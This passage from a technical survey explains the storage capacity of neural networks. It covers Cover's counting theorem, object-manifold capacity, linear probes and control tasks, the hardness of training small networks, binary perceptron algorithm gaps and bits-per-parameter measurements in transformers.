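| 0° (identical) | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 10° | 1.80 | 3.60 |
| 60° | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| nearly 180° | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Unrelated random points in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so pairs at 90° give Cover's two points per weight. Closer pairs let the unit store more points but fewer separate items than Cover's formula gives. In tests with classifiers trained on random pairs, the capacity formula was off by less than 1% even in five dimensions. Lopez, Schröder and Opper had found the same formula in 1995 with the replica method.

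For larger groups, each extra member uses up a further fraction of a weight, equal to the probability that a random hyperplane separates it from the members already counted, given that those members are all on the same side. The result for triplets agreed well with simulations but is not exact everywhere. For three points 120° apart in a plane through the origin, it gives 0.46 triplets per weight, while a whole plane has a capacity of 0.40.

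### Clouds of points

A neural network produces a slightly different pattern of activity for every picture of a dog. Researchers call the set of all these patterns an object manifold. Manifold capacity is the number of manifolds per neuron at which hyperplanes can realise half of the labellings that give every point in a manifold the same label. If each manifold is a single point, the capacity is 2.

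Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, also calculated the opposite extreme, in which each cloud fills an entire flat subspace of D dimensions. A separating hyperplane cannot cross any of these subspaces, so it must run parallel to all of them. This uses up D weights per cloud. With n neurons and P clouds, n − PD weights are left to separate what are now P points. The capacity is therefore reached when P = 2(n − PD), or

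P/n = 2 / (1 + 2D).

With 1,000 neurons, a linear readout can separate 2,000 points, 667 lines, 400 planes or 95 ten-dimensional subspaces. The capacity for clouds of finite size lies between the capacities for points and subspaces, so it is also proportional to the number of neurons, even if each cloud contains infinitely many points.

The capacity of a finite cloud depends mainly on its radius R, measured relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and its effective dimension D, the number of directions in which it varies. Both are calculated from the points that determine where the separating hyperplane can go, so they can differ from the cloud's overall size and dimension. An approximate formula is

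capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D.

For D = 20, the capacity is 0.06 at R = 2, 0.10 at R = 1 and 0.25 at R = 0.5. The formula fails for very small clouds, where it gives a capacity above 2, the limit for single points.

Clouds are also harder to separate when their centres all lie in similar directions. *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* (2022) includes such correlations between clouds in the capacity calculation, then applies it to data from deep networks.

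### Manifold capacity in trained networks

To measure capacity directly, one can project the clouds onto a small number of random directions and check how often a random labelling is still separable. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020), a study of transformers, searches for the number of directions at which about half of the labellings are separable. The capacity is the number of clouds divided by this number of directions.

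*Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) tracks the clouds for ImageNet classes through the layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. From layer to layer, the clouds' radius shrinks and their centres become less correlated. Their effective dimension hardly changes, staying close to 2 ln m, where m is the number of images sampled per class. The dimension may therefore depend more on the sample size than on the class, so comparisons between networks need the same number of images per class.

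In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), Chou, Le and colleagues used manifold capacity to study how networks learn. In "lazy" training, the hidden layers barely change and the network mainly adjusts its output weights, while in "rich" training the hidden layers develop features suited to the task. They trained two image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used a scale factor to control how fast the hidden layers learned relative to the output weights. They then measured the last layer's capacity on test images.

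Accuracy rose in both kinds of training, but capacity was higher when training was richer. The paper's formula for the directly measured capacity adds up probabilities of success instead of failure, so as printed it would give easily separable clouds a low capacity. Chou and colleagues also proved, for a simplified network with one hidden layer, that capacity after one training step increases with the learning rate, and that accuracy increases with capacity. The proof does not cover later steps.

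Radius and dimension can change in opposite directions. In small networks trained on artificial clouds, moderately rich training reduced both, while very rich training reduced the dimension further at the cost of a larger radius. In VGG-11, the geometry went through four stages, although accuracy levelled off early:

- The clouds contracted.
- They became more aligned with one another.
- The alignment fell and the clouds moved apart.
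- The centres became slightly less aligned still.

Chou and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, on standard neuroscience tasks. Each network had 300 units, and the rank of the initial weight matrix varied. Networks with low initial rank gained more capacity during training, but only because they started with less. All the networks finished with about the same capacity, and those with low initial rank had a larger radius and a smaller dimension.

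High capacity on the training task did not always carry over to new classes. The researchers fitted a linear classifier for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 to the last layer of networks trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the new classes improved up to a scale factor of about 0.1, then dropped sharply at around 1, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not drop. In VGG-11 the drop came with larger clouds whose axes were more aligned with the centres of other clouds. In ResNet-18 it came with a higher dimension, so no single geometric measure predicts the failure in both networks.

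### Covering the classes with balls

Memorisation bounds can also depend on the structure of the data. The results for N arbitrary points require more parameters as N grows, even if the extra points are near-copies of earlier ones. *Memorization With Neural Nets* (Dirksen, Finke and Genzel, 2024) instead covers each class with balls and bounds network size by the number of balls. Each ball's radius must be somewhat smaller than the distance from its centre to the nearest ball centre of the other class, so balls can be large far from the other class but must be small near the boundary.

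Their algorithm builds a network with two hidden layers of threshold units:

1. Add random hyperplanes to the first hidden layer until at least one lies between any two points with opposite labels.
2. Pick a point x with the label 1, and give it a unit in the second layer. This unit counts the hyperplanes that have x on their 0 side and the input on their 1 side. It outputs 1 if the count is lower than for every point labelled 0.
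3. Remove all the points labelled 1 for which this unit outputs 1, which usually include neighbours of x. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until none are left.
4. Let the output unit compute the OR of the second layer.

With very many hyperplanes, the count is proportional to the distance from x. The unit then responds inside a ball around x that extends to the nearest point labelled 0, and this ball contains at least one whole ball of the covering. The second layer therefore needs at most M units, where M is the number of balls covering the class labelled 1. The size of the first layer depends on the number of balls covering the other class only through its logarithm, so it is better to give the label 1 to the class that needs fewer balls. The first layer also grows as the classes come closer together and as the points within each ball vary in more directions.

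None of these quantities has to grow with the number of points. If each class consists of ten compact clusters, one network size is enough for any number of points, even infinitely many. This advantage disappears when every point needs its own ball. On a line with alternating labels, the algorithm needs one second-layer unit for each point labelled 1, while a deep threshold network can manage with roughly √N units. Dirksen and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could do well in both cases.

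*Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* adapts the method to networks whose answer stays the same when an image is shifted. It defines the distance between two images as the smallest distance over all shifts, so one ball covers an image and all its shifted copies. With three shifted copies of each image added to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the ordinary network needed 3.98 times as many second-layer units as the convolutional network had second-layer filters. For CIFAR-10, expanded the same way, it needed 3.92 times as many.

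On the original images, which are already centred, the two methods needed similar numbers. The convolutional network also used more parameters in total, because each of its second-layer filters has a weight for every position in the image.

These experiments also show how much structure the images have. On MNIST, the number of units needed rises slowly until the network fits about 90% of the digits, after which each additional digit needs its own unit. On CIFAR-10, this happens at about 40% of the images. Pixel distances therefore group handwritten digits fairly well but photographs poorly.

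### What a perfect linear probe can show

A linear probe is a threshold unit trained to read some property from a network's hidden activations, such as whether a word is a noun. Researchers often take high accuracy as evidence that the network represents the property. But the function counting theorem shows that a probe with d activations and a threshold can fit any labelling of d + 1 points in general position. For a layer with 4,096 activations, that is 4,097 examples, and the probe can fit half of all labellings of 8,194 examples. A perfect fit to fewer than 8,194 examples is therefore little evidence that the network represents the property.

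*Before the Choice* (2026) describes a probe trained on 2,625 examples, each with 5,376 activations. A linear probe of this size could fit any yes-or-no labelling of its training set. For random labels, Cover's calculation implies that nearly every new point would remain ambiguous. In a follow-up experiment, the score on one control test improved from 0.394 with about 218 examples to 0.752 with 852.

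*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports results for 1,272 probes on language models, of which 591 ranked the correct answer in their top ten for at least 95% of the training examples. On test examples, 165 of these still ranked it in their top ten at least half of the time. The other 426, about 72%, did so less than 10% of the time and had only memorised their training data.

### Control tasks

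Testing on new examples does not always expose memorisation, because the same words can appear in both the training and test sets. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to deal with this. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the method to part-of-speech tagging. In the control task, each distinct word gets a random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. If "walk" is randomly tagged as an adjective, a probe can learn this only by memorising the word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, so a selectivity of zero shows only that the probe can recognise words.

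A control has to match the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's chain of thought lead to success on a task. Here the likely shortcut is a state's position in the chain. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe can learn only how often states at each position lead to success.

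The study measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control. The average lead was 0.263 on hidden states from Qwen 2.5 7B and slightly larger, 0.284, on those from LLaMA 3.1 8B. These differences are large, since guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) tests probes on a parity task, where the answer is whether a count is odd or even. Control probes score between 0.498 and 0.502, about chance, while real probes score at least 0.9997. This gap makes it unlikely that the real probes succeed by memorising.

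*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, argues that control tasks are unnecessary if no word appears in both the training and test sets. This is a good argument against word memorisation, since memorising the training words does not help with new ones. The paper also relies on its probe being a single linear layer without a bias, which it describes as having the least capacity to memorise. But even this probe can fit any labelling of d points in general position in d dimensions, so the protection against memorisation comes from the separate word lists.

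### Separable dichotomies as a measure of neural activity

Neuroscientists use the same count, called shattering dimensionality, to describe what a population of neurons represents. They record activity under several experimental conditions, then count the ways of splitting the conditions into two classes that a linear decoder can read out.

Three yes-or-no features give eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. If each neuron responds to a single feature or to a weighted sum of features, the eight average patterns form the corners of a (possibly stretched) cube, and a hyperplane can separate only 7 of the 35 splits. Three of these are the features themselves, and the other four each group one corner with its three neighbours. The XOR of two features is not separable. If the patterns instead span seven dimensions, all 35 splits are separable.

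The extra dimensions come from neurons that respond nonlinearly to combinations of features. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, reported that neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task. The review *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that nonlinear mixtures raise the dimension of the population's activity, which lets a linear readout make many more classifications.

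Having more separable splits is not always better. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) describes abstraction as reducing dimensionality by using features that different situations share, which helps an animal generalise to new ones. Researchers therefore often also report how well a decoder trained on some conditions performs on others.

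Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, tracked this trade-off during learning. They recorded 376 neurons in two macaques, starting with the first session on a new task. A colour and a shape appeared one after the other, and their XOR predicted whether the animal would get a reward. The shapes also varied in width, which did not affect the reward, so there were eight conditions and 35 splits.

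With 376 neurons and only eight average patterns, a linear decoder could fit every split of the averages even if the differences were pure noise, so the measure is informative only when the decoder is tested on trials it was not trained on. Wójcik and colleagues measured the mean decoding accuracy over all 35 splits, and it fell significantly as the animals learned. Colour, shape and width became harder to decode, but the XOR did not. The share of variance along the main direction of activity rose from 47% to 58%. When the animals later met new stimuli that followed the same rule, the activity for old and new stimuli lined up along a shared direction.

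## What training reaches, and how storage is measured

The capacities in the earlier sections describe when suitable weights exist, but training still has to find them. For a single threshold unit, each labelled point puts one linear inequality on the weights, and linear programming solves the resulting system in polynomial time. With two hidden units, no known method runs in polynomial time on every set of labelled points.

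### Three units are enough to make fitting hard

Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, studied a network with n binary inputs and, like the XOR network, two hidden threshold units and one output unit. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights reproduce a given list of labels. A fast method for this problem would therefore give fast methods for thousands of others that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as the travelling salesman problem.

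Their proof translates a puzzle called set splitting, which Lovász had shown to be NP-complete, into labelled points. The puzzle consists of some items and a list of groups of items. The task is to divide the items into two parts so that no group lies entirely in one part. Each item gets its own input, and the labels are as follows:

- The point where every input is 0 has the label 1.
- Each point with a single 1, which stands for one item, has the label 0.
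- Each group's point, with a 1 for every item in the group, has the label 1.

Suppose the output unit computes AND. Both hidden units must output 1 on every point labelled 1, and at least one must output 0 on each item's point. Put an item in part A if the first hidden unit outputs 0 on its point, and in part B otherwise.

No group can lie entirely in part A. The first unit outputs 1 when all inputs are 0, so its threshold t is negative. If a group lay entirely in part A, each of its items would have a weight of t or less. Because t is negative, their total would also be t or less, and the unit would output 0 on a point labelled 1. The same argument applies to part B and the second unit, so any weights that fit the labels give a solution to the puzzle.

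A solution to the puzzle also gives suitable weights. With three items and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, dividing the items into {2} and {1, 3} gives the two hidden units the weights (3, −1, 3) and (−1, 3, −1), both with a threshold of −1/2. Adding three inputs and six points forces the output unit to act as an AND. The problem stays NP-complete if all the weights must be 1 or −1, or if the two hidden units can differ only in their thresholds.

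These results concern the worst case for a fixed network, and a different network may make the same labels easy to fit. Blum and Rivest give the example of a network whose output unit computes XOR. Its label depends on the sign of a product of two linear functions, which is a quadratic function of the inputs. A single threshold unit with a quadratic boundary can therefore fit the same labels, and linear programming finds its weights. With 100 inputs, this unit has about 5,000 weights, compared with about 200 in the original network.

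Blum and Rivest left open whether the problem is also hard for smooth units. Jones later proved it NP-hard for two sigmoid hidden units, according to *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021). That paper shows that training slightly larger networks is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is probably harder than any problem in NP.

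Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that training a network with one hidden layer of any size is NP-hard even with two inputs, for both threshold units and ReLUs. If the number of hidden units is also fixed, training can be done in polynomial time. By the function counting theorem, a threshold unit with n inputs can divide N points in at most about N^n ways, so two hidden units have at most about N^(2n) combinations to check. Froese and Hertrich show that the exponent has to grow with n, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

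### The gap for weights of 1 and −1

Hardness proofs use specially built sets of points, so random points could be easier. The best-studied random case is a threshold unit whose weights are all 1 or −1. Its capacity is 0.833 labels per weight, but the known algorithms do not reach it.

Early studies of capacity used the obvious algorithm for small n, trying all 2^n settings of the weights. The most successful fast algorithms pass messages between weights and points. Each message is an estimate of how strongly the rest of the data favours 1 or −1 for a particular weight, and the algorithm updates these estimates until they settle.

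*Efficient supervised learning in networks with binary synapses* (2007) reports that this method reaches a load of just over 0.7. In *Learning by message-passing in networks of discrete synapses*, a simplified version that processes the patterns one after another reaches about 0.5. Feeding each weight's current estimate back as a gradually increasing bias raises the load to about 0.75, according to *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks* (2016).

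The loads that algorithms provably reach are much lower. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, 2026) cites Jo and Lee's algorithm, which has one of the best guarantees. It is an online algorithm, meaning it sets the weights one at a time, using only the input values that belong to the weights set so far, and never revises a weight.

| For random points and weights of 1 and −1 | Labels per weight |
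|---|---|
| Solutions exist | up to 0.833 |
| Best algorithms in experiments | 0.75 to 0.77 |
| Proved limit for every online algorithm | below 0.367 |
| Jo and Lee's online algorithm, proved | at least 0.327 |

A unit with 10,000 weights can therefore store about 8,330 random labels, but the best algorithms find weights for only 7,500 to 7,700.

Because nearly all solutions are isolated from one another, physicists proposed that algorithms succeed only by finding rare clusters of connected solutions. Li and Schoenbach proved part of this proposal by showing that, at every load, the probability that an online algorithm ends at an isolated solution goes to zero as n grows.

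Suppose the algorithm has only a few weights left to set. Two solutions that agree on all the earlier weights are close together, so at most one isolated solution can share those weights. To reach it, the algorithm must choose the correct sign for each remaining weight. The remaining inputs are statistically interchangeable, so a successful algorithm would have to choose nearly the same signs if it treated each of them as the next to arrive. Li and Schoenbach show that signs chosen this way are rarely the only ones that complete a solution.

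An earlier theorem shows that stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the data change slightly, have at most about an 84% chance of finding an isolated solution. Neither theorem rules out a fast algorithm that finds clustered solutions at loads up to 0.833, and *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024) notes that further work on algorithms might close the gap.

*Binary perceptron computational gap* (Stojnic, 2025) estimates that fast algorithms can find solutions up to a load of about 0.776. The second level of the calculation gives 0.8331, the load up to which solutions exist, and higher levels give lower values that settle near 0.776 by the fifth. Physicists separately calculated that the clusters break up at loads between 0.77 and 0.78. The two results agree closely, but no theorem connects Stojnic's higher levels with what algorithms can do.

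### Replacing labels with coin flips

For networks too complicated to analyse, researchers measure storage by training on random labels. These labels have no pattern, so a network can fit them only by storing them. Researchers add points or shrink the network until the fit fails, which gives an estimate of its capacity. The estimate is a lower bound, because training may fail even when suitable weights exist.

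Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made this test well known in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers on images with random labels, leaving the training settings unchanged. A version of the Inception network with 1.65 million parameters fitted all the random labels of CIFAR-10, but its test accuracy was 9.8%, about chance for ten classes. The same network reached 86% to 89% test accuracy when trained on the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

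A network that can fit any labels has a VC dimension too large for the usual bounds to predict its error on new images. The bounds would be the same for a network trained on true labels that does well and one trained on random labels that does no better than chance.

The experiments did not find the capacity of these networks. The 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels contain about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per parameter, and the network might have been able to store many more. Whether a network fitted the labels also depended on how it was trained. AlexNet, another classifier, fitted 99.8% of the random labels without weight decay, which penalises large weights, but training failed to converge when weight decay was used.

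### Two thresholds in small networks

Friedland and Krell measured storage in networks with up to four inputs and one hidden layer of up to eight units. They added random points one at a time and trained the network on all possible labellings, or on a random sample of 32,768 labellings when there were more than 15 points. Full storage ends when training can no longer fit every labelling, and half storage ends when it can no longer fit half of them.

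Networks with k inputs and h hidden units learned every labelling of up to about hk + 1 points, and half the labellings of about twice as many. The guaranteed capacity of a layer of h threshold units is also hk + 1 for points in general position, although these networks used ReLUs. When a set of points failed, Friedland and Krell tried up to 20 random sets, which favours sets that are easy to shatter. With two hidden units and three, four or five inputs, they found sets of 9, 11 and 13 points that the network shattered, two more than hk + 1.

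They claim that for every feed-forward network the two points are at most one and two labels per weight, respectively, so capacity grows strictly linearly with the number of weights. Their proof assumes that only the sign of each weight matters. The signs of n weights allow at most 2^n labellings, but half of all labellings of 2n points is 2^(2n−1), so signs alone could not reach the half-storage point. The claim also fails for deep ReLU networks, which can store N labels with about √N weights if the weights are precise enough.

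*A Practical Approach to Sizing Neural Networks* (Friedland, Metere and Krell, 2018) adds the rule that, in deeper networks, a layer can store no more labels than the previous layer has units. For the XOR network, the rule gives 6 + 2 = 8 labels, compared with a guaranteed capacity of 5. The rule is wrong as a general limit because a layer produces a new set of outputs for each stored point, so the next layer can store far more labels than the previous layer has units. For example, the deep threshold network that Rajput and colleagues built stores N labels with about √N units in its later layers.

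In the experiments, networks with more than one hidden layer usually stored far fewer labels than those with one. Friedland and Krell used the optimiser L-BFGS, which estimates how the error surface curves, because the more common methods Adam and SGD mostly failed to fit the data. The measurements for deep networks therefore partly reflect how hard those networks are to train.

### Bits per parameter in transformers

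A transformer predicts one of thousands of tokens, so studies of them count bits instead of yes-or-no labels. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. Each person had a name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a gender, all chosen at random. Each person's attributes contain 47.6 bits. With 10 million people and 160 million possible names, each name adds 4 bits, so the whole dataset contains about 516 million bits.

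Allen-Zhu and Li calculated how many bits a model must hold to predict the names and attributes as well as it does. They used models with 1 million to 500 million parameters and datasets of 10,000 to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models that needed to store at most 1.8 bits per parameter learned their data almost perfectly, so about 290 million parameters are enough to store the 516 million bits.

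This ratio hardly depended on the architecture, even when Allen-Zhu and Li removed the feed-forward layers. Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 did not noticeably reduce it, so at least a quarter of the storage in the 8-bit weights held facts. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the ratio to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random tokens instead of biographies in *How much do language models memorize?* Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 704 bits. They calculated how many bits were needed to encode each sequence using the trained model's predictions, and counted the saving relative to 704 bits as stored information. They took each model's capacity to be the largest total over all dataset sizes.

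The models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added only 9%. Individual models ranged from about 2.9 to 4.2. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters can store about 5,100 of the random sequences.

The constant is not the same for all transformers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same method to another family of models and found a capacity of about 0.78 bits per parameter. Capacity still grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

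### A width that grows like log N

Basareh and colleagues argued in October 2026 that such measurements underestimate how well transformers scale. Their facts are random triples in the form (Paris, capital of, France), with three relations and up to 16,640 entities. Each subject–relation pair has one random object, so n entities give N = 3n facts with N log₂ n bits in total.

For each of 11 dataset sizes, from 45 to 49,920 facts, they searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact. They tuned the training settings separately for each size, running 60 trials with each of two learning-rate schedules and using three random seeds per trial.

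The smallest width d rose from 3.3 to 19 (averages over the seeds), and the formula

d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

fitted well. A statistical test rejected a power law, in which d grows like a fixed power of N. With only the sizes up to 6,240 facts, the test could not reject a power law, so the conclusion depends on the three largest datasets.

The paper's main comparison counts the 12d² + 15d weights in the attention and feed-forward layers. This number grows like (log N)², more slowly than the √N in the theorem for transformers. The count leaves out the embedding table, which has d numbers for every entity and relation and so grows faster than N. The paper also reports the totals with the table included.

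| Facts N | Smallest width d | Share of weights outside the table | Bits per weight outside the table | Bits per weight in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 75% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 32% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 8% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 1% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

For the largest dataset, the facts contain about 700,000 bits, but the model has only 4,617 weights outside the table. Even at 32 bits each, these weights could hold at most 148,000 bits, so the table must hold at least 550,000 bits.

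Counting bits explains the logarithm. Each entity is the subject of three facts, whose objects take 3 log₂ n bits to specify. If every number in the table stores about 2.2 bits, an entity's row needs about 3 log₂ n / 2.2 numbers. For 16,640 entities this gives 19, which matches the measured width. The width should therefore grow like log n if transformers store a constant number of bits per weight, and the constant here is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's.

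Another experiment in the paper supports this. Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of entities, which changes the size of the table. The last two columns come from applying their formulas for bits and weights to the measured widths.

| Entities | Relations | Smallest width | All weights | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,216 | 1 | 6.0 | 55,800 | 2.2 |
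| 3,072 | 3 | 15.3 | 50,200 | 2.1 |
| 576 | 16 | 38.0 | 40,400 | 2.1 |
| 96 | 96 | 45.0 | 33,600 | 1.8 |

The share of weights in the table falls from almost all in the first row to only a quarter in the last. The width changes by a factor of more than seven, but the number of bits per weight hardly changes. If a model instead spelled out names with a fixed vocabulary, the table would stop gaining rows. The width of a one-layer model would then eventually have to grow at least as fast as √N, because about 12d² weights of limited precision would have to hold the facts.

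The constant can still differ between architectures. OLMo-3, a more recent design than GPT-2, learned 6,240 facts at width 6, while the GPT-2 design needed a width of 14.3. OLMo-3's result is about 5.3 bits per weight if the model uses the same table for inputs and outputs, or 2.7 if it uses separate tables.

### More layers at a fixed width

Basareh and colleagues also fixed the width at 8 and measured how many facts a model could learn as they added layers. The number of facts grew more slowly than the number of layers. Their test rejected linear growth but could not distinguish logarithmic growth from a power law with an exponent of 0.65. The last two columns are again calculated from their formulas.

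| Layers | Facts learned | All weights | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 730 | 2,900 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1,580 | 6,000 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2,560 | 10,400 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 3,290 | 15,800 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 4,850 | 26,900 | 1.9 |

Going from 1 layer to 16 multiplies the number of facts by 6.6, the number of weights by 9.4, and the number of stored bits by 8.9. Much of the apparent loss from depth therefore comes from counting facts per layer. The table has a row for every entity, so it does not grow in proportion to the number of layers. Each fact also contains more bits when there are more possible objects.

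Storage falls from 2.4 bits per weight with 2 layers to 1.9 with 16, and insufficient training may be the reason. Every depth had the same limit of 40,000 training steps. Successful runs typically used 51% of the steps with one layer, but 77% to 91% with more layers. Deeper models were also more likely to reach perfect accuracy and then lose it.

### Exposure, training budget and tuning

The number of times a model sees each fact strongly affects how much it stores. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, cutting exposures per fact from 1,000 to 100 halved capacity to about 1 bit per parameter. Differences between architectures also appeared at 100 exposures. The LLaMA and Mistral designs stored 1.3 times less than GPT-2, and removing feed-forward layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.

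Irrelevant text makes the effect stronger. When seven eighths of the training tokens were useless, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but only by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000. Putting a special token at the start of the useful text reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

A fixed training budget can therefore distort a comparison between dataset sizes. Morris and colleagues trained every model for a million steps of 2,048 sequences. Each sequence appears about 128,000 times in training if the dataset has 16,000 sequences, but only 256 times if it has 8 million. In a run they examined closely, the model had stored less from the two largest datasets than from smaller ones, and they expected the amount to keep rising with more training.

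Measured capacity can be zero even when a network has partly learned its data. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured the capacity of adapters, small sets of extra weights that researchers train while leaving a pretrained model unchanged. The study counts a random sequence only if its code length drops below 704 bits, the length achievable with no knowledge of the sequence. The pretrained Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 1,068 bits because it was predicting ordinary text. On the largest dataset, training reduced this to about 840 bits within the budget of 16,000 steps. The adapter had learned what random tokens look like in general, but no sequence fell below the cutoff, so the measured capacity was zero.

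Tuning can change the measured growth law as well as the constant. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the smallest width needed for N facts grew like N^0.73 to N^0.77 instead of log N. The number of weights outside the table grew like N^1.5, faster than the number of facts. With this limited tuning, data with regularities, such as relations that hold in both directions, needed the same width as random data. With the full search, which also covered weight decay and the learning-rate schedule, regular data needed a smaller width from 360 facts onwards.

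Random batches also inflated the measured width, because an unlucky batch could make the error jump and the model then needed many steps to recover. Basareh and colleagues avoided this by using the whole dataset in every step, which also gave each fact the same number of exposures at every dataset size.
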